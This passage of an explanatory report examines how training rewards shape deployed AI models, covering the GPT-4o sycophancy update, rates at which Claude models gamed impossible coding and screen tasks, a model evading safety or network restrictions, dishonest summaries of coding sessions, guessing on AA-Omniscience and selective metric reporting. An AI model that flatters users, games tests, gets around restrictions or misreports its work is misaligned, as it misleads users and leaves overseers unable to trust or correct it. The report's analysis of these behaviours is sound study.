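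The comparison would be most useful if the researchers repeated it with training sets of different sizes, from 680 questions to 100,000, because adding questions averages out the luck in results but not a judge's consistent mistakes. They could then estimate how many resolved questions are needed before training on results works better than training on a judge's scores. Developers could compare that number with how many resolved questions they can collect and how long they can wait.

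## What deployed AI systems show

Companies that sell AI systems rarely publish comparisons as careful as that, but they do publish reports on their finished models and occasionally on an update that went wrong. These reports give some idea of what each kind of reward does in systems that millions of people use.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company gave a short explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and a longer one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

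OpenAI trains these models on several rewards at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The update also included changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

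A weighted average shows how changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid reply gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.6 from users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.7 from the main reward and 0.9 from users' ratings.

| Weight on users' ratings | Total reward, candid reply | Total reward, flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
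| 20% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.76 |

If the weight starts at 10% and two changes each add ten percentage points, the flattering reply overtakes the candid one only after both changes. OpenAI's accounts omit the real weights and what the main reward measured.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to please users would score well on those ratings, so the trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem.

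The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't explicitly report flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Users and experts were both judging the model's replies, so the case doesn't show that judgement in general makes a bad reward. A thumbs-up reliably shows that someone liked a reply, but it is much weaker evidence that the reply helped them.

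Afterwards, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would bring the reward closer to results, much as hindsight ratings did for Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots. Most of its other changes were to how it judged its models. It added tests for flattery to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, planned trials with volunteers, and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when users' ratings were good.

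OpenAI also used a judged reward to correct the harm from an earlier one. Its system card for GPT-5 (its report on the new model), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, describes scoring replies for flattery and using the scores as a reward in training. For conversations with people in distress, OpenAI brought in better-informed judges. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes a 65–80% reduction in undesirable replies to work with more than 170 mental health experts.

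The GPT-4o case fits the experiments in which policies learned to mislead their evaluators, and it happened in a product people were using. But OpenAI withdrew all the changes together, so the return to normal doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Passing tests without doing the task

A model trained on automatic tests is rewarded without anyone's approval, but it can learn to pass a test without doing the task. Developers now check for this before release, sometimes by giving a model tasks that have no honest solution. An honest model would report that it couldn't do them, so a model that passes has gamed the test.

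*Reward Hacking*, an independent summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 gamed such tasks. Some tasks involved writing code, and others operating software through its graphical interface.

| Model | Coding, ordinary instructions | Coding, told not to game | Screen tasks, ordinary instructions | Screen tasks, told not to game |
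|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Running the same model with and without an instruction not to game the test isolates the instruction's effect. The instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate of gaming by nearly half on coding tasks and by more than two thirds on screen tasks. Mythos Preview can therefore often tell gaming from honest work, but doesn't always act on the difference unless asked. On screen tasks, Opus 4.6 gamed the test more often with the instruction, though this may be chance.

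These rates don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Google reported far lower rates for Gemini 4 Carbon (Help Net Security, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*, 2026). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computer tasks, Carbon tried to cheat 0.4% of the time and never succeeded. That is about one attempted cheat in every four runs through the whole set. Even with no successful cheats in four runs, the true rate of successful cheating could still be around 1%.

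Google also reported that, when its own teams used Carbon for coding, alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with their instructions fell by almost 80%. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5 and reported in July 2026 that the model occasionally tried to get around safety or network restrictions in order to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. One would expect such attempts from a model trained to get tasks done, though the figures don't establish that the reward caused them.

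Evidence from training itself is rarer. A guide to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, published by the company Digital Applied (2026), gives figures for coding tasks where the risk of gaming the grader was high. In about 24% of training episodes on these tasks, the model showed hidden signs of knowing that it was being graded, and in 6% it actively exploited this. A model can know about the grading and still do the work properly, so the 6% figure is the better measure of harm.

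The same guide describes a test in which Anthropic asked models to summarize a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for its sibling Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was also more likely to call a real fault a design decision. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5 in June, so this kind of dishonesty can fall a long way in a few months, but the figures don't show which change in training was responsible.

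All such counts depend on the developer's ability to recognize cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 reports that in March 2026 an improved detector found nine more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The correction lowered the model's score from 74.72% to 74.01%. A reported rate of zero means that the developer's detector found no cheating, but a better detector might find some.

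### How often leading models guess

Rewarding only right answers also encourages a model to guess when it doesn't know, a problem that Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, raised when it introduced a test called AA-Omniscience. The test asks factual questions and allows the model to decline. Artificial Analysis calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

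In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The firm ran the Google models at high reasoning effort and the others at their maximum setting.

Some models also answer more questions correctly, so the hallucination rate alone doesn't show which model is more useful. The firm's net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which means that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly. The table includes the other figures, calculated from the published ones, and a score that deducts nine points for each mistake, the penalty that Kalai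 and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 90%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Score if a mistake costs nine points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 54 | about 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 46 | about 29 |

Each model comes first on one of the three scales. A developer who rewarded only right answers would prefer Opus, one who subtracted a point for each mistake would prefer Carbon, and one who needed 90% confidence would prefer Argon.

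These numbers don't show that Google punished wrong answers in training while OpenAI and Anthropic did not, partly because the hallucination rate also depends on how much a model knows. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of the questions they answer. One answers 60 questions out of 100, getting 54 right and 6 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 6 out of 46, or 13%. The other answers 90, getting 81 right and 9 wrong, and declines 10. Its rate is 9 out of 19, or 47%, although its answers are just as reliable.

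Knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference between the real models. In the table, Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions it answered and Opus on about 79%. But a developer could produce that difference by subtracting points for mistakes, showing the model examples of declining to answer, or instructing it to be cautious. A model can also give a wrong answer without guessing, if it has learned a falsehood and is confident in it.

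The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis found in September 2026 that it had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate as 88% and lists its training methods as undisclosed. Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026, so older rates aren't strictly comparable with Argon's 4%. The new questions are unlikely to explain a drop as large as 88% to 4%, but without knowing how Google trained either model, nobody outside the company can tell whether a new reward caused it.

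### The rewards developers use

Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained R1 to reason, because of their cost and the risk of reward hacking, but used preference-based reward models at the final stage.

More recent Chinese models rely on judges that apply written criteria. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 replaced score-only reward models with the policy itself, which evaluates answers in writing against a set of criteria. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also judges its own answers, comparing them in pairs. For Kimi K3, an agentic judge writes the criteria, then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament of paired comparisons.

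When a policy judges its own answers, the judge has the same general knowledge as the policy and improves with it. This narrows the information gap, but the judge will also share the policy's false beliefs and mark them as correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that none of these developers reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated. Calibration may matter less for the Kimi models, since a ranking only has to put the better answer first. However, comparisons were easier for the policy to exploit in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

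OpenAI combines the two kinds of reward. In its account of the GPT-4o update, it says that when choosing rewards it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), and whether users like them. An answer key can settle correctness for some tasks, and users' ratings directly measure whether they like the answers. The other criteria require a judge.

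Less is known about the balance at Anthropic and Google. The figures on training episodes for Fable 5 show that Anthropic trains on coding tasks with graders, but not how much weight the graders' scores carry relative to other rewards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model card lists the usual range of data and types of method.

Mowshowitz also writes, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He suggests that this is how relying too much on AI judges might show up in a finished product. This is one user's impression, and a model could behave that way for other reasons, such as training on incomplete tests.

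### What companies' reports can establish

Successive models differ in much more than their rewards. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored Argon 23 points higher on an overall index of ability than Google's previous model outside the smaller Flash series. A more capable model may cheat less because it can do more of the tasks honestly, even if its reward is just as easy to exploit. It may also be better at recognizing a test. Mowshowitz reports that Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence on how much this affects its results is mixed.

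Companies also choose which results to publish and what to compare them with. Mowshowitz found that Google's safety report compared Argon with one earlier model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He thought the clearest case was flattery, the behaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI changed its own figure for GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% around the model's launch. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model that month. The two figures can't be measuring the same thing, so a reader's idea of how often the model makes things up would depend heavily on which one they saw.

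Even measurements made in good faith can rank two models in opposite order. Google found that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in its internal tests, while Artificial Analysis found that Carbon's hallucination rate was nearly three times as high. Both findings could be right, because a model might invent less when working from documents and still guess more when asked for facts from memory.

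To learn what a reward did, a developer would need to compare the model with a copy that differs only in that reward. OpenAI may have had something close to such a copy for the GPT-4o update, since it tests many adjustments separately before combining them. It could have measured flattery in versions trained with and without the thumbs-up reward, but it reported only an early assessment that each change in the update may have played a part.
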